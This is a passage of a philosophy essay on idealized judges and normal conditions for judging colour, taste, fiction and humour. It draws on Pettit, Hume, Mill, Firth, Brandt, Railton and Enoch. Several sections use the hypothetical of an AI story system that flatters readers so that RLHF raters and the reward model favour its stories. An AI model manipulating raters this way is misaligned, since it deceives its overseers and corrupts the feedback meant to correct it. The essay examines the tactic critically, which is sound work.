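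Pettit's method does not resolve this case. People hesitate and look for an explanation, and they may even find one, such as the background or a small difference between two people's eyes. But the explanation doesn't show which side to discount. If half of all viewers pick one chip and half pick another, excluding either half raises agreement by the same amount.

People who see alike but require different amounts of blue before they call a thing "blue" should still agree about which of two chips is bluer. Their different uses of the word would not explain a disagreement about that. In *A New Argument from Interpersonal Variation to Subjectivism about Color*, Hansen builds a comparative version of the argument from disagreement, which he claims undermines a recent reply from philosophers who think colours are objective.

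A defender of Pettit can accept that there's no fact about which chip is pure blue and still hold that there's a fact about whether the tomato is red, because it looks red under nearly all ordinary conditions. This seems right to me for clear cases like this one. Paint manufacturers who need more precision choose a standard lamp and background. That works, but they are declaring a standard rather than discovering that other lamps distort colors.

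Reactions to stories also differ between ordinary conditions. A ghost story is more frightening when read alone at night than on a crowded morning train, and people read in both settings. Being the most enjoyable time to read the story doesn't make night the normal condition, since a glass of wine might also make the story more enjoyable.

### Qualities without convergence

Pettit's account has more trouble with tastes on which people never converge. Coriander tastes of soap to some people, and part of the cause seems to be an inherited difference in smell. Learning this doesn't make either side hesitate about its verdict. Kölbel (2020) argues that aesthetic judgments are judge-dependent, meaning roughly that whether a judgment is correct depends on who makes it. Coriander looks like a good case for this view.

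Taken literally, the agreement rule gives a much less tolerant answer. Suppose 10% of people carry the relevant gene and find that coriander tastes of soap, while everybody else enjoys it. The chance that two randomly chosen people agree is 82%. Discounting the carriers raises it to 100%, so the rule counts the gene as an unfavourable factor and the carriers as wrong about how coriander tastes. If 90% of people had the gene, the rule would count the non-carriers as wrong instead.

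People more or less let the majority decide what counts as normal colour vision. Roughly one man in twelve with northern European ancestry has some difficulty telling red from green, and nobody concludes that red is relative. But this majority can sort red and green beads that look alike to a colour-blind person, and a machine that measures wavelengths will confirm the sorting. People who like coriander can't demonstrate any comparable ability to those who taste soap. If anything, carriers of the gene variant linked to the soapy taste are more sensitive to certain smells. So the two cases differ in who can tell things apart, and counting how many people agree doesn't measure that.

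The account works much better when applied to one person's reactions. Ann reads a story once with a headache and once without, reacts differently, hesitates and looks for a cause. If headaches make her dislike books she otherwise likes, discounting her reactions during them makes her more consistent with herself over the years, whether or not she agrees with Ben about anything. This lets the relativist say that Ann can be wrong about what is good for Ann, without appealing to a critic. But she must be able to compare her reactions under different conditions. If the system has flattered her before every story she has ever read, nothing in her own history would make her hesitate.

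### When everyone is distorted alike

The same difficulty applies to whole populations. Pettit's three elements start from a difference between reactions, so a distortion that affects every judge in the same way never triggers them. The moon, for example, looks larger near the horizon to almost everybody. People know this is an illusion because they can measure the moon's apparent width and get the same result wherever it is in the sky, but they have no similar measurement to check their enjoyment against.

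Suppose ten readers give a story scores ranging from 3 to 9, but all give it an 8 after a system flatters them. A rule that favors the conditions producing the most agreement would discount the unflattered scores and treat the absence of flattery as the perturbing factor. A drug that made people love everything would pass this test even more easily.

The weaker of the two replies appeals to the long run. Perhaps flattery wears off, or readers meet people whom the system hasn't reached, and the disagreement comes back. This may be true of clumsy flattery, but it implies that flattery is bad only when the system does it badly. If a system's flattery reached everyone and never wore off, its stories would be good on this view.

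The stronger reply extends Vallentyne's principle by requiring that reactions respond to differences between the things judged. This rules out the drug, because people who love a shopping list exactly as much as a novel aren't responding to either. It doesn't rule out flattery that leaves the ranking unchanged. If flattery adds two points to every story, so that a 3 becomes a 5 and a 6 becomes an 8, the flattered readers can still tell good stories from bad ones, and they agree and disagree with each other exactly as much as before.

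Such flattery would do no harm in RLHF if it came before every story, because only the difference between two scores counts. It does harm when the system flatters readers only before its own stories. If its story and a rival's would otherwise have tied, and the two points carry over into the reward model's scores, readers would prefer the system's story about 88% of the time. Showing readers the same stories without the compliments would reveal the effect, but not whether to trust the flattered or the unflattered readers. Both groups are consistent and can tell stories apart, so these criteria don't favor either group, just as they didn't favor either background for the grey square.

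Most people break the tie on the grounds that the compliment is about the reader, while the score is supposed to be about the story. This reason to discount the flattered score comes from a view about what the reaction is meant to concern, not from agreement, so Pettit's account would need that view as an extra premise.

### One definition for every quality

In *How (not) to specify normal conditions for response-dependent concepts*, Jussi Haukioja (2007) distinguishes topic-neutral definitions, which describe normal conditions in the same way for every response-dependent concept, from topic-specific ones, which describe them separately for colours, tastes and so on. He argues that topic-neutral definitions, such as Pettit's, fail and that the conditions have to be topic-specific.

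The cases above give his conclusion some support. A rule about agreement would treat colour blindness and the coriander gene the same way, since in both a minority with unusual biology disagrees with everyone else. Yet it's right to discount the minority about red and wrong to do so about coriander. A definition for colour could mention the ability to tell surfaces apart, and one for taste could leave it out.

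Pettit can reply that his account fixes a procedure, which finds different bad factors for different qualities. Sodium light, for example, disqualifies someone judging paint but is irrelevant to someone judging jokes. This reply answers the complaint that one list can't serve every quality, but not the complaint that the procedure itself gives the wrong result for coriander.

Even when normal conditions are defined topic by topic, each definition must still avoid the three early failures, and a fixed list is more tempting when the subject is narrow. For fiction, somebody would have to decide whether a headache, a famous author's name, a compliment or a glass of wine belongs on the list, and give a reason that doesn't assume which stories are good. "It makes readers disagree" is a reason to list some of these, probably including the headache, but not a compliment that every reader gets.

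## Experienced critics as the judges

A reader can be a poor judge of a novel even when no headache, compliment or wine distorts her reaction. If it is only the second novel she has read, she can't yet tell a stock plot from a fresh one. The best-known argument for trusting experienced critics is in Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* reports that he wrote the essay in some haste, after he withdrew two others from a planned book and left it too short to print.

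Hume starts with two common opinions that seem to conflict. One is that beauty is a feeling in the person who looks or reads, so nobody's feeling can be mistaken. The other is that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would sound as silly as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume wants to hold both that beauty is in the mind and that some people have better taste than others.

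### The fever and the key in the wine

Hume begins with the bodily senses. A man with a fever distrusts his own palate, and a man with jaundice doesn't claim to judge colours. Every creature has a sound state and a defective one, and Hume thinks only the sound state can set a standard. He adds that people already treat colour this way, even if they think it exists only in the senses. For Hume, judging a poem also takes a calm mind, collected thoughts and attention to the work.

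This seems to fit the schema, with healthy people as the judges and calm attention as the conditions. Scholars dispute whether Hume would accept it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he denies that verdicts of taste are true or false.

So far Hume has only described normal conditions. He goes further with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask that everyone expects to be excellent. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other calls it good apart from a slight taste of iron. People laugh at both of them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The people who laughed had no fever. They lacked what Hume calls delicacy, which he defines as senses so fine that nothing in the mixture escapes them. (Strictly, each kinsman missed something too, because neither noticed both tastes.)

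The key proves that iron and leather were in the wine, but not that they made it worse. Windsor (2023) notices this gap in *Not Circular*, and it causes problems later.

### Five marks of a true judge

Hume lists five marks of what he calls a true judge.

| Mark | What it contributes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | Ability to notice faint or mixed features | The critic responds only to the obvious |
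| Practice | Exactness, from long experience of an art and from rereading the work | The critic is confused and hesitant |
| Comparison | A sense of scale, from knowing better and worse works | The critic admires trivial beauties |
| Freedom from prejudice | Protection from friendship, envy and the habits of one's own time | The critic's natural feelings are distorted |
| Good sense | A check on prejudice, and a grasp of how a work's parts serve its purpose | The critic misses the beauties of design |

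Health and freedom from prejudice remove what Pettit calls perturbing factors. Delicacy, practice and comparison add abilities that a perfectly healthy and fair person may lack. Good sense does some of both. Hume's judge is therefore much more than a normal person in normal conditions. Hume accepts that such judges are rare, and he takes their joint verdict as the standard of taste.

Winegar (2011) explains in *Good Sense, Art, and Morality in Hume's ‘Of the Standard of Taste’* that freedom from prejudice requires the judge to be neutral and also to take up the viewpoint of the audience for whom the artist made the work. A modern critic of an ancient speech must imagine the crowd that heard it, with its opinions and grudges. Hume limits this requirement, however. He won't share an ancient poet's approval of cruelty, and he counts that approval as a flaw in the poem.

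Even true judges differ in temperament. Hume thinks a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that none of these preferences is an error. In Winegar's example, all true judges agree that *Macbeth* and *Othello* are superb, but one prefers *Macbeth* and another *Othello*. Their joint verdict therefore ranks Milton above Ogilby but leaves many closer pairs unranked. Some scholars read Hume's judges as imaginary perfect critics who never disagree. On that reading, disagreement would leave no pairs unranked, but we couldn't consult the judges to learn their verdicts.

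### The circularity charge

Many readers have accused Hume of arguing in a circle. Kivy (1967), in *Hume's Standard of Taste*, sets out the charge in three steps:

1. Good works of art are the ones that good critics approve of.
2. Good critics are the ones who have the five marks.
3. The critics who have the five marks are the ones who approve of good works of art.

If all three steps hold, any group of friends can call itself the good critics and call whatever it likes good art. The account would then be empty, just as it would be empty to define normal conditions as whatever conditions make people's reactions correct.

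Kivy replies that the third step is false for three of the marks, because we can recognize them outside art. We can recognize good sense in any kind of reasoning, and fair-mindedness in moral disputes. For delicacy, he relies on another of Hume's essays, which connects delicate taste with delicate passions, meaning strong emotional reactions to life's events. The passage he quotes supports this with the claim that women have both stronger feelings and a finer taste in dress, which is weak evidence. He concedes that practice and comparison remain circular, since on his reading a critic must practise on beautiful things and compare excellent ones.

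Windsor thinks Kivy puts the difficulty in the wrong place. Practice and comparison only require many varied works, including bad ones, because a critic who had studied only masterpieces couldn't judge how bad a bad poem is. Delicacy is the harder requirement. Hume recommended cultivating taste as a consolation for people who feel life's troubles too strongly, which suggests that they don't already have good taste. A delicate critic must also not only detect a feature, as the kinsmen detected iron, but feel the right pleasure or displeasure at it, and it's hard to say which feeling is right without asking people of delicate taste.

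Windsor's way out is the test of time, the usual name for Hume's idea that lasting admiration across countries and centuries shows that a work is good. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased Paris and London. No one has to identify any true judges to observe this. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Some works have pleased people in many places and periods.
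2. By studying these works, people can form general rules about which features please and which displease, when the features are strong and easy to notice.
3. Someone who responds to the same features when they are faint or mixed with others has delicacy.
4. Such people can judge new works that time hasn't tested.

The rules, like the key in the cask, can provide evidence of who is the better judge. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery arguing about Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's receding hand is too large. The other accepts the rule about proportion and that it applies to this kind of painting (it wouldn't apply to a cubist one), and admits she missed the fault. After several such episodes, she has reason to think her companion has the finer eye. The rules can't replace the critic, though, because one oversized hand settles very little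 about how good the painting is.

I think this answers the charge of circularity as a point of logic, but as evidence the test of time is less independent of critics than the argument needs. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, and the usual account credits a critic, Roberto Longhi, with reviving his reputation in the twentieth. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who started the acclaim, provided that it became general and lasting. But the people who choose which books to reprint and teach also choose what later readers can come to like, so a poem that nobody reprinted was never tested. Hume himself says that people of delicate taste have unusual social influence and that each convert to a poet wins more converts.

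The test of time can help reveal a distortion that affects everybody, which Pettit's method couldn't detect. Hume observes that authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but foreigners and later generations, who aren't swayed by either, see the faults. Similarly, if a system flatters every reader this year, people who find only the story in two hundred years will read it without the compliments. But any flattery within the story would survive, and a developer can't wait two hundred years.

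Kivy also raises a different problem. Suppose Smith praises a poem and cites a critic who agrees with him, and Jones replies that the critic lacks good sense. "Good sense" is partly a description and partly a compliment, so their argument about the value of the poem has become an argument about the value of the critic. Windsor answers that we can check a critic's reasoning and fairness against facts, but he accepts that the deeper question of why these five marks are the ones that matter remains. Hume answers that everyone agrees they do. Windsor doubts this, since people may best appreciate some dance music in a state where they lack good sense. He suggests that each kind of art might have its own community of taste and its own marks of a good critic.

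### Why care what critics enjoy?

Suppose that Hume can identify the true judges without circularity, and that they love long, quiet novels while Ann loves thrillers. It isn't obvious why their enjoyment should matter to her. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued in 2002 that this is the real problem with Hume's standard, more serious than circularity.

His answer also depends on the test of time. If a book has moved people across centuries and cultures, it is probably unusually rewarding. A critic who can appreciate such books fully has an ability that Ann could develop, and the critic's preferences among other books are evidence of what would reward Ann most if she developed it. Ann should care about those preferences for her own sake, because the critic can point her to better experiences than she has now.

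Hume mentions a drawback of training that weakens this answer. He says that a person used to the finest works feels pain at very inferior ones, while an unpractised person can enjoy a crude painting or a vulgar ballad. Suppose Ann now reads twenty thrillers a year and enjoys each at 7 out of 10. After training, she would read five long novels, enjoying each at 9, and have time for only ten thrillers, which she would enjoy at 4. Her total would fall from 140 to 85. Adding up scores is crude, and one great novel might be worth more than any number of thrillers. But Levinson's argument shows at most that the best books give trained readers more than thrillers give untrained ones. It doesn't show that training leaves everybody better off, and it gives Ann little reason to pick the critic's novel tonight, before she has had any training.

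Levinson later worried about a different cost. If everyone trained their taste to perfection, everyone would have the same preferences, and people would lose what he calls their aesthetic personality. He offered three replies, which Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, rejects:

- Perfect critics would have reached the same taste by different paths. Riggle objects that Levinson defines aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, and a person's past can cause those preferences without being one of them.
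- They could still have favourites among equally good works. Riggle asks why such preferences should count towards aesthetic personality, since Levinson's theory leads one to expect that perfect critics share the aesthetic ones.
- They would experience the same works differently. Riggle replies that if they like the same works in every genre, their experiences have probably converged too, because those experiences are their reasons for liking the works.

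Riggle also doubts that the worry threatens the ideal. A person may have good practical reasons to keep an unusual taste, just as someone may have practical reasons to believe a comforting falsehood, but those reasons don't make the taste aesthetically better. I find this convincing. Wanting to stay herself may be a good reason for Ann to skip the training, but it isn't evidence that her thrillers are better books.

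### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill similarly relied on experienced judges to compare pleasures in general. He wanted to show that some pleasures are better in kind, so a larger amount of a lower pleasure can't always make up for losing a higher one. His test for comparing two pleasures is to ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, even when it brings more discontent, it is the better pleasure. Where they disagree, Mill accepts the majority's verdict as final.

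Mill's judges need fewer qualifications than Hume's, mainly acquaintance with both pleasures and an ability to enjoy them. One objection is that people who have tried both still disagree. Many people enjoy both poetry and thrillers but choose the thriller most evenings. If 55 of 100 experienced readers prefer poetry, the other 45 are experienced too, and the majority vote gives them no reason to think they are mistaken about their own pleasure.

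Mill foresaw part of this objection. He said that the capacity for higher pleasures dies easily without use, and that people who settle for lower pleasures have often lost it. This is surely true of some people. But if choosing the thriller is enough to show that a reader has lost the capacity, then no qualified reader can ever vote for thrillers, and Mill's test is circular in the same way as Hume's. Mill needs a separate sign that a reader can still enjoy poetry, such as noticing things in a poem that other readers miss.

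### Which readers should the system please?

Suppose average readers give the system's story A an 8 and experienced readers give it a 5, while story B gets a 6 from average readers and an 8 from experienced ones. If actual users decide quality and most of them are average readers, A is better. On Hume's view, B is probably better, though A can still be a good story of its kind. If A is for tired commuters, an experienced reader has to judge it from their position, and she may have given it a 5 only because she dislikes light fiction.

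Of the five ways of raising a score, only writing a better story would work on Hume's judge. A lie about the author or a compliment shouldn't affect a reader who attends only to the story, and drinks would spoil the calm Hume asks for. Months of reading one kind of story would give a reader plenty of practice but no other kinds to compare it with, and Hume considers a person who hasn't made such comparisons unqualified to judge.

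Ideal critics have this resistance by definition, however. A developer who hires critics gets real people, with rivalries and some vanity, who may give high ratings to literary allusions that make them feel clever.

Practised readers are still worth consulting about a story for commuters. Hume thinks that a first reading is hurried and confused, and that some showy writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. Commuters who rate a story after one reading can't report whether they would tire of its style. Developers could test whether the practised readers had noticed this problem in A by giving commuters ten stories in A's style and collecting a score after each. If the scores fall from 8 towards 5, the practised readers probably noticed early what the commuters found out later. If the scores stay at 8, the two groups may just like different things, and the critics' opinion of B gives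 the commuters little reason to switch.

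## Fully informed selves and ideal observers

Ann has little reason to care what Hume's critics enjoy if she doesn't enjoy the same things. A theory can address this by appealing to how Ann herself would react if she knew more. Other theories appeal to a judge who has no ties to anybody. The better-informed Ann and this judge are both imaginary, so neither has the rivalries and vanity of hired critics.

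Philosophers developed most of these theories for morality or for a person's well-being, so applying them to stories takes some adjustment. Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, compares the moral version to theories of colour because it makes right and wrong depend on how impartial spectators would react. He traces it to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers Francis Hutcheson, Hume and Adam Smith.

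### Three imaginary judges

Roderick Firth gave the impartial judge its best-known modern form in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On his theory, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer has six characteristics:

1. It is omniscient about non-ethical facts. If it also knew which acts were wrong, the definition would be circular.
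2. It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can picture all these facts vividly and at once. A person can know that a famine killed a million people without picturing any of them.
3. It is disinterested. It can want children to have enough to eat, but it can't favour Ann's children because they are Ann's.
4. It is dispassionate. Firth puts the same restriction on emotions, which rules out jealousy, self-love and personal hatred.
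5. It is consistent, so it reacts in the same way to the same act every time.
6. It is a normal human being in all other respects.

Ben-Moshe reports in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth admitted any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God".

Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, quotes Richard Brandt's 1955 list of the merits of ideal observer theory. One is that it explains why people value advice from someone knowledgeable and impartial, and why they withdraw opinions when they notice that self-interest or ignorance led to them. Another is that it explains how two people can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was wrong.

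Brandt later did much to develop the second kind of judge, a person's own better-informed self. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind at the right moments. These are the facts available from the science and public evidence of her day. This judge therefore knows far less than Firth's, and she keeps her own attachments. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) calls theories of this type full information accounts and says Mill's competent judges helped inspire them.

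A fully informed self may want things for herself that would be useless to the person she is advising, and may not want things that would be useful to that person. Ann's fully informed self knows who the murderer is in every detective story, so she has little desire to read one. Peter Railton therefore changed the question to what the informed self would want her ordinary self to want, given the ordinary self's situation. In his own example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

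The third account, in Lewis's 1989 paper, makes all of us the judges. Lewis says the ideal conditions for valuing a thing are those of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, in which we imagine as thoroughly as we can what having it would be like. For him, to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict who desires a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. Lewis doesn't require anyone to be impartial, and he wants the theory to use only ordinary facts about psychology.

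Suppose Ann's brother writes a ghost story. Firth's observer can't give it any credit for being her brother's, but Railton's advisor may want Ann to read it for that reason. Lewis would ask whether people like us, after fully imagining a life with such stories in it, would want to want them.

### What information corrects

Bernard Williams gave the standard example in "Internal and External Reasons". A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does.

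The man wants a gin and tonic, and he wants this particular glass because he believes it contains one. When someone tells him it contains petrol, he stops wanting the glass but still wants a gin and tonic. Any want that rests on a false belief can be corrected in this way.

Sobel's examples involve other kinds of ignorance. A woman badly wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Unlike the man with the petrol, she hasn't misidentified what she wants, but she is wrong about what life with him would be like. Another example is someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. He may have no false belief to correct, and describing the taste to him probably wouldn't create the desire. This is why full information accounts usually include experience as well as facts.

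Full information doesn't make a drunk reader sober, and she may enjoy the story just as much after learning that she is drunk. In Pettit's terms, information removes a limiting factor, while drink is a perturbing one. The theories therefore need extra conditions. Brandt, in his early work, required a calm frame of mind, and Railton requires an advisor who makes no errors of reasoning. A lie about a story's author works like the label on the petrol, so learning the truth can undo any enjoyment that depended on the lie. Flattery is harder to correct with information, because Ann can know that the system compliments every reader and still feel pleased. And if the system has spent months reshaping her taste, her informed self starts out with the reshaped taste.

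The philosopher David Enoch doubts that people who think wants determine value have a good reason to prefer corrected wants to actual ones. Even if they do, it isn't clear that full information is possible, or that it always improves a judge.

### One mind and several lives

To compare two options, a fully informed judge has to know what each would be like. Ann can read two short stories, and a researcher can ask half the readers to read them in the opposite order. Lives are harder to compare. Suppose that Ann could enter an enclosed convent or join a touring band, and that the better life for her is the one she would prefer after experiencing both.

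Sobel himself raised doubts about this in 1994, and Connie Rosati did so in 1995. If Ann lives the two lives one after the other, she reaches the second with memories of the first. A nun who remembers the tour bus doesn't have the experience of a nun who has hardly left her village. Five possible lives can be lived in 120 different orders, and the theory doesn't specify which order gives the right verdict.

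Sobel also considered a version in which Ann lives each life without any memory of the others and recovers all the memories at the end. The final Ann would remember both the nun's peace at prayer and the drummer's boredom with silence, but she might not have the nun's faith. Rosati goes further, arguing that the traits that allow a person to appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. A judge who could appreciate every life might have lost the traits that make her Ann, and Ann could reasonably ask why this stranger's preference should settle what is good for her.

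A defender can correctly reply that people choose between lives all the time on partial information, and that more information usually helps. But these theories claim that the fully informed judge's preference *makes* one life better. If no such judge is possible, it's unclear what a partly informed person gets closer to by learning more.

A smaller version of the problem arises in reading. If training has spoiled thrillers for Ann, neither her trained nor her untrained self can enjoy both thrillers and quiet novels fully enough to compare them.

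### Facts that spoil dinner

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), doubted that vivid information always improves a person's desires. If someone at a dinner party vividly pictured the food going through everybody's digestive system, he would lose his appetite. Everything he pictured would be true, but it seems wrong to say he had discovered that the dinner was bad.

The facts about petrol and digestion each remove a want when they come to mind. But petrol harms a person who drinks it without thinking about it, whereas digestion spoils dinner only for people who think about it. Railton's advisor can use this difference because she has to say whether she wants Ann, who will be thinking about the conversation, to have some stew, not whether she would like some herself while picturing digestion. She probably does want Ann to have some.

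The advisor then mainly predicts how much the ordinary Ann will enjoy dinner. But some of Ann's actual reactions may come after she has had three drinks. The advisor needs a further reason to disregard those evenings, or she has to accept that Ann's enjoyment of them counts.

Limiting the judge to relevant facts leads back to a whatever-it-takes definition if "relevant" means "such that it improves her judgment". In 1988, J. David Velleman raised a related difficulty for Brandt's requirement of vividness. The same fact can be presented in a sentence, a diagram or a film, and each may affect a person differently. Someone might still want to eat meat after reading about a slaughterhouse but not after watching a film of one. Requiring the most vivid version doesn't obviously help, since it may also be the most misleading.

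The problem is worse for fiction. A reader who kept vividly in mind that the characters don't exist, and that an author may have killed one off to meet a deadline, might not enjoy any novel.

### Could an ideal observer get a joke?

Firth's dispassionate observer could still be amused by a pun, because his definition of "dispassionate" excludes emotions directed at particular individuals as such, not ordinary amusement. But the observer would miss some jokes. When Ann's sister imitates their father, much of what makes it funny to Ann is that he is *their* father.

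Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that even a moral judge should be passionate, partly because passion motivates action. Ben-Moshe objects that Firth's observer is so idealized, and so far removed from human sensibilities, that it is unclear why its verdicts should motivate anyone.

Two of Firth's other conditions, omniscience and consistency, are a bigger problem for comedy. An omniscient observer knows every punchline in advance, so no joke can surprise it. A consistent observer must also react to a joke the same way on the hundredth hearing as on the first. If jokes are funny only when such an observer would laugh, then jokes that depend on surprise are never funny. Firth designed the observer to judge acts, where foresight presumably does no harm.

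A more modest judge avoids these problems. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) treats the comedian John Cleese as a "comedic saint". A joke is funny if Cleese would find it funny when he isn't very drunk or distracted, nobody is threatening him, and he understands all the references. These conditions remove the usual perturbing factors and give him only the information the joke requires, so he doesn't know the punchline in advance.

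The paper replies to Nick Zangwill, who objects that if rightness is just a disposition to win approval, a person who tries to do right is only trying to impress somebody. It imagines two women, Brandi, who wants saints to like her because saints are popular, and Alicia, who wants virtuous people to approve of her actions because she thinks their approval is what makes actions right. Alicia would stop caring about their approval if rightness consisted in something else, and she doesn't seem shallow. Similarly, one comedian might want Cleese to laugh because that would make the joke a good one, and another because she wants an invitation to his parties. Only the second would be just as happy if he laughed out of politeness.

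### Would the judges agree?

The paper allows that comedic saints other than Cleese, such as Steve Martin, may find different things funny. It counts a joke as funny if at least one saint would be amused, whereas Firth requires that every ideal observer would react in the same way.

The choice between these rules matters a lot if judges differ. Suppose 20 qualified judges react independently. A joke that each has a 90% chance of finding funny would amuse all 20 only about 12% of the time, so it would usually fail under Firth's rule. A joke that each has a 10% chance of finding funny would amuse at least one of them about 88% of the time, so it would usually count as funny under the other rule. Real judges' reactions aren't independent, which makes the rules differ less, but neither rule looks right for both jokes.

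Ideal observers might agree on some questions and not others. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson's point that this would put morality somewhere between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. Ben-Moshe finds a similar division in Adam Smith, who thought that manners esteemed as polite in Russia would seem barbaric at the French court, and that both standards might suit their circumstances. On Ben-Moshe's reading, each society first forms its own idea of an impartial spectator, who applies that society's standards fairly. A universal spectator then limits those standards by counting the interests of everyone affected, including slaves whom a slaveholding society's own spectator could leave out.

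In *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, Koons (2003) argues that ideal judges wouldn't agree widely enough for their reactions to determine what is right. He targets any theory on which an emotion, desire or similar state *makes* moral claims true. He sets aside theories on which an act is wrong if it *merits* anger, because they already include a standard for anger.

His first argument is that no single emotion can fill the schema's blank for a reaction. After Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in a Tibetan monastery, a surviving monk expressed sadness about the stain on the soldiers' souls. Other people would feel anger or bitterness, and none of these feelings is a mistake. Anger is also appropriate towards incompetence, which needn't be immoral, so a longer list such as "anger or disgust or sadness" doesn't pick out wrong acts either. This seems right about emotions,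 but it doesn't affect Lewis's theory, since a desire to desire something isn't an emotion.

The second argument is meant to cover Lewis too. Lewis worried that people might have been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value seasickness and petty sleaze. A common reply is that only people's actual dispositions count. Koons answers that those differ too, and that ideal conditions wouldn't remove the differences. Someone committed to animal rights would probably condemn killing animals painlessly for food, even with complete information and a perfect imagination, and someone else might not. People's moral commitments and upbringing shape their reactions, so there is no neutral set of reactions for ideal conditions to reveal. Koons calls the belief in one "the myth of the innocent disposition".

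This leaves a defender three bad options. If the judges keep their commitments, their reactions diverge. If the theory admits only judges with the *correct* commitments, it is circular. If it strips the judges of every commitment, Koons thinks their remaining reactions would be too crude to settle most moral questions.

Koons then argues that morality doesn't need reactions to play this role. Creatures would probably never develop morality if they didn't care about one another, but those who do care can work out rules against cruelty by reasoning about what people need, and can use their feelings as evidence. For example, if a remark humiliated someone, that is evidence that making it was wrong. Koons rejects theories based on reactions because moral argument presupposes a single right answer, which these theories can't guarantee.

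Koons argues that because commitments shape reactions, fully informed people would disagree. This inference needs more support than he gives it. Some commitments rest on false beliefs, and information would remove those, just as it removes the desire for the glass of petrol. His example of a painless death is a good one, because two people could agree on every fact about it and still react differently. But one example doesn't show how common such cases are.

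The conclusion about morality doesn't carry over to jokes, because hardly anyone assumes there must be one right answer about whether a joke is funny. The point about innocent dispositions still applies, because the comedians Ann grew up with did a lot to shape her sense of humour, and giving her more facts won't uncover one that nobody has influenced.

### Estimating a reaction nobody has had

Kawall quotes two philosophers who think it is a serious problem that nobody can consult an omniscient observer. Linda Zagzebski says that it is hard to imagine being omniscient and omnipercipient, and harder still to imagine how one would then react. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, discussing Hume, points out that people's guesses about the observer's reactions would differ, just as their guesses about an action's real effects do, so the observer wouldn't give them a common standard.

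Kawall replies that people only have to predict the observer's reactions, not share its point of view. Somebody can predict what a bat will do without being able to navigate by echoes. He adds that the theory is an account of what rightness is, and doesn't require anyone to decide what to do by imagining omniscience. People can use whatever methods work, including talking to others who can see their biases. The observer's reaction to a white lie might depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, but there is no reason to think so. Kawall thinks people can be confident of the reaction in ordinary cases, such as torture.

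The comparison with bats is less helpful than it looks, because people learned to predict bats by watching them, and nobody has ever watched an ideal observer. We are confident that an ideal observer would condemn torture because real people condemn it when they are calm and know what it involves. Where informed people disagree, as they do about painlessly killing animals, there is much less to base a prediction on.

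Ben-Moshe is also sceptical of Kawall's solutions, and prefers to build the judge out of real reactions from the start. In Smith's account, people learn to see themselves through other people's approval and disapproval. They then notice that some onlookers don't know the facts or have a stake in the matter, and they imagine an onlooker without these faults. Each improvement corrects a fault that somebody has noticed in a real judge, so the imagined onlooker keeps any faults that nobody has noticed.

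Sobel describes a similar test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers clean the person's palate between flavours, make sure he is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. Neither he nor the testers know which answer to expect. Testers can actually make all these corrections, and a real person tastes the ice cream.

A researcher could treat readers of a political satire similarly, explaining more of the references before each rereading. Suppose the average score they give it rises from 5 to 6, then to 6.5 and 6.75. The gains halve each time, and if that continues the score will level off at 7, a reasonable estimate of what fully informed readers would give it. Coherent extrapolated volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. It would require estimates like this about nearly everything.

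Estimating what a fully informed person would want from how their desires change as they learn more assumes that the next fact will matter less than the last one did. Williams's drinker, who mistakes petrol for gin, could learn the bottle's age, its price and where it was sold, and want the drink slightly more each time, then stop wanting it once he learned it was petrol.

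## Whether there is a reason to idealize the judge

Brandt, Railton and Lewis base value on what people would want if they knew more or imagined better, rather than on what they actually want. Philosophers call this idealization, and in "Why Idealize?" (2005) David Enoch argued that most theorists who rely on it have no good reason to. His argument is relevant to stories and jokes as well as morality, because it applies to anyone who thinks that reactions make a thing good but wants to ignore the reactions of drunk or misinformed people.

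### The watch

It makes sense to check that a watch's battery is charged, because a weak battery can make the watch show the wrong time. The watch can be wrong because the time doesn't depend on it. Enoch then imagines that the watch's reading *makes* it that time. Whatever the watch showed would be right, so a new battery couldn't make it more accurate.

Imagine a village where, by law, it is noon whenever the church clock strikes twelve. The villagers may have reasons to repair a slow clock, such as catching trains, but they can't say that it strikes noon at the wrong time. Enoch's argument, step by step, is that theorists of value are in a similar position:

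1. The ordinary reason to improve a procedure is that it will then more reliably match a fact that doesn't depend on it.
2. If reactions make things good, there is no independent fact about goodness for them to match.
3. So a theorist who thinks reactions make things good can't use the ordinary reason for preferring improved reactions.
4. Any other reason must fit the concerns that made the theory attractive, and those concerns are about actual people. Railton wanted a person's good to be something that engages her, and Williams wanted reasons that could explain what people do.
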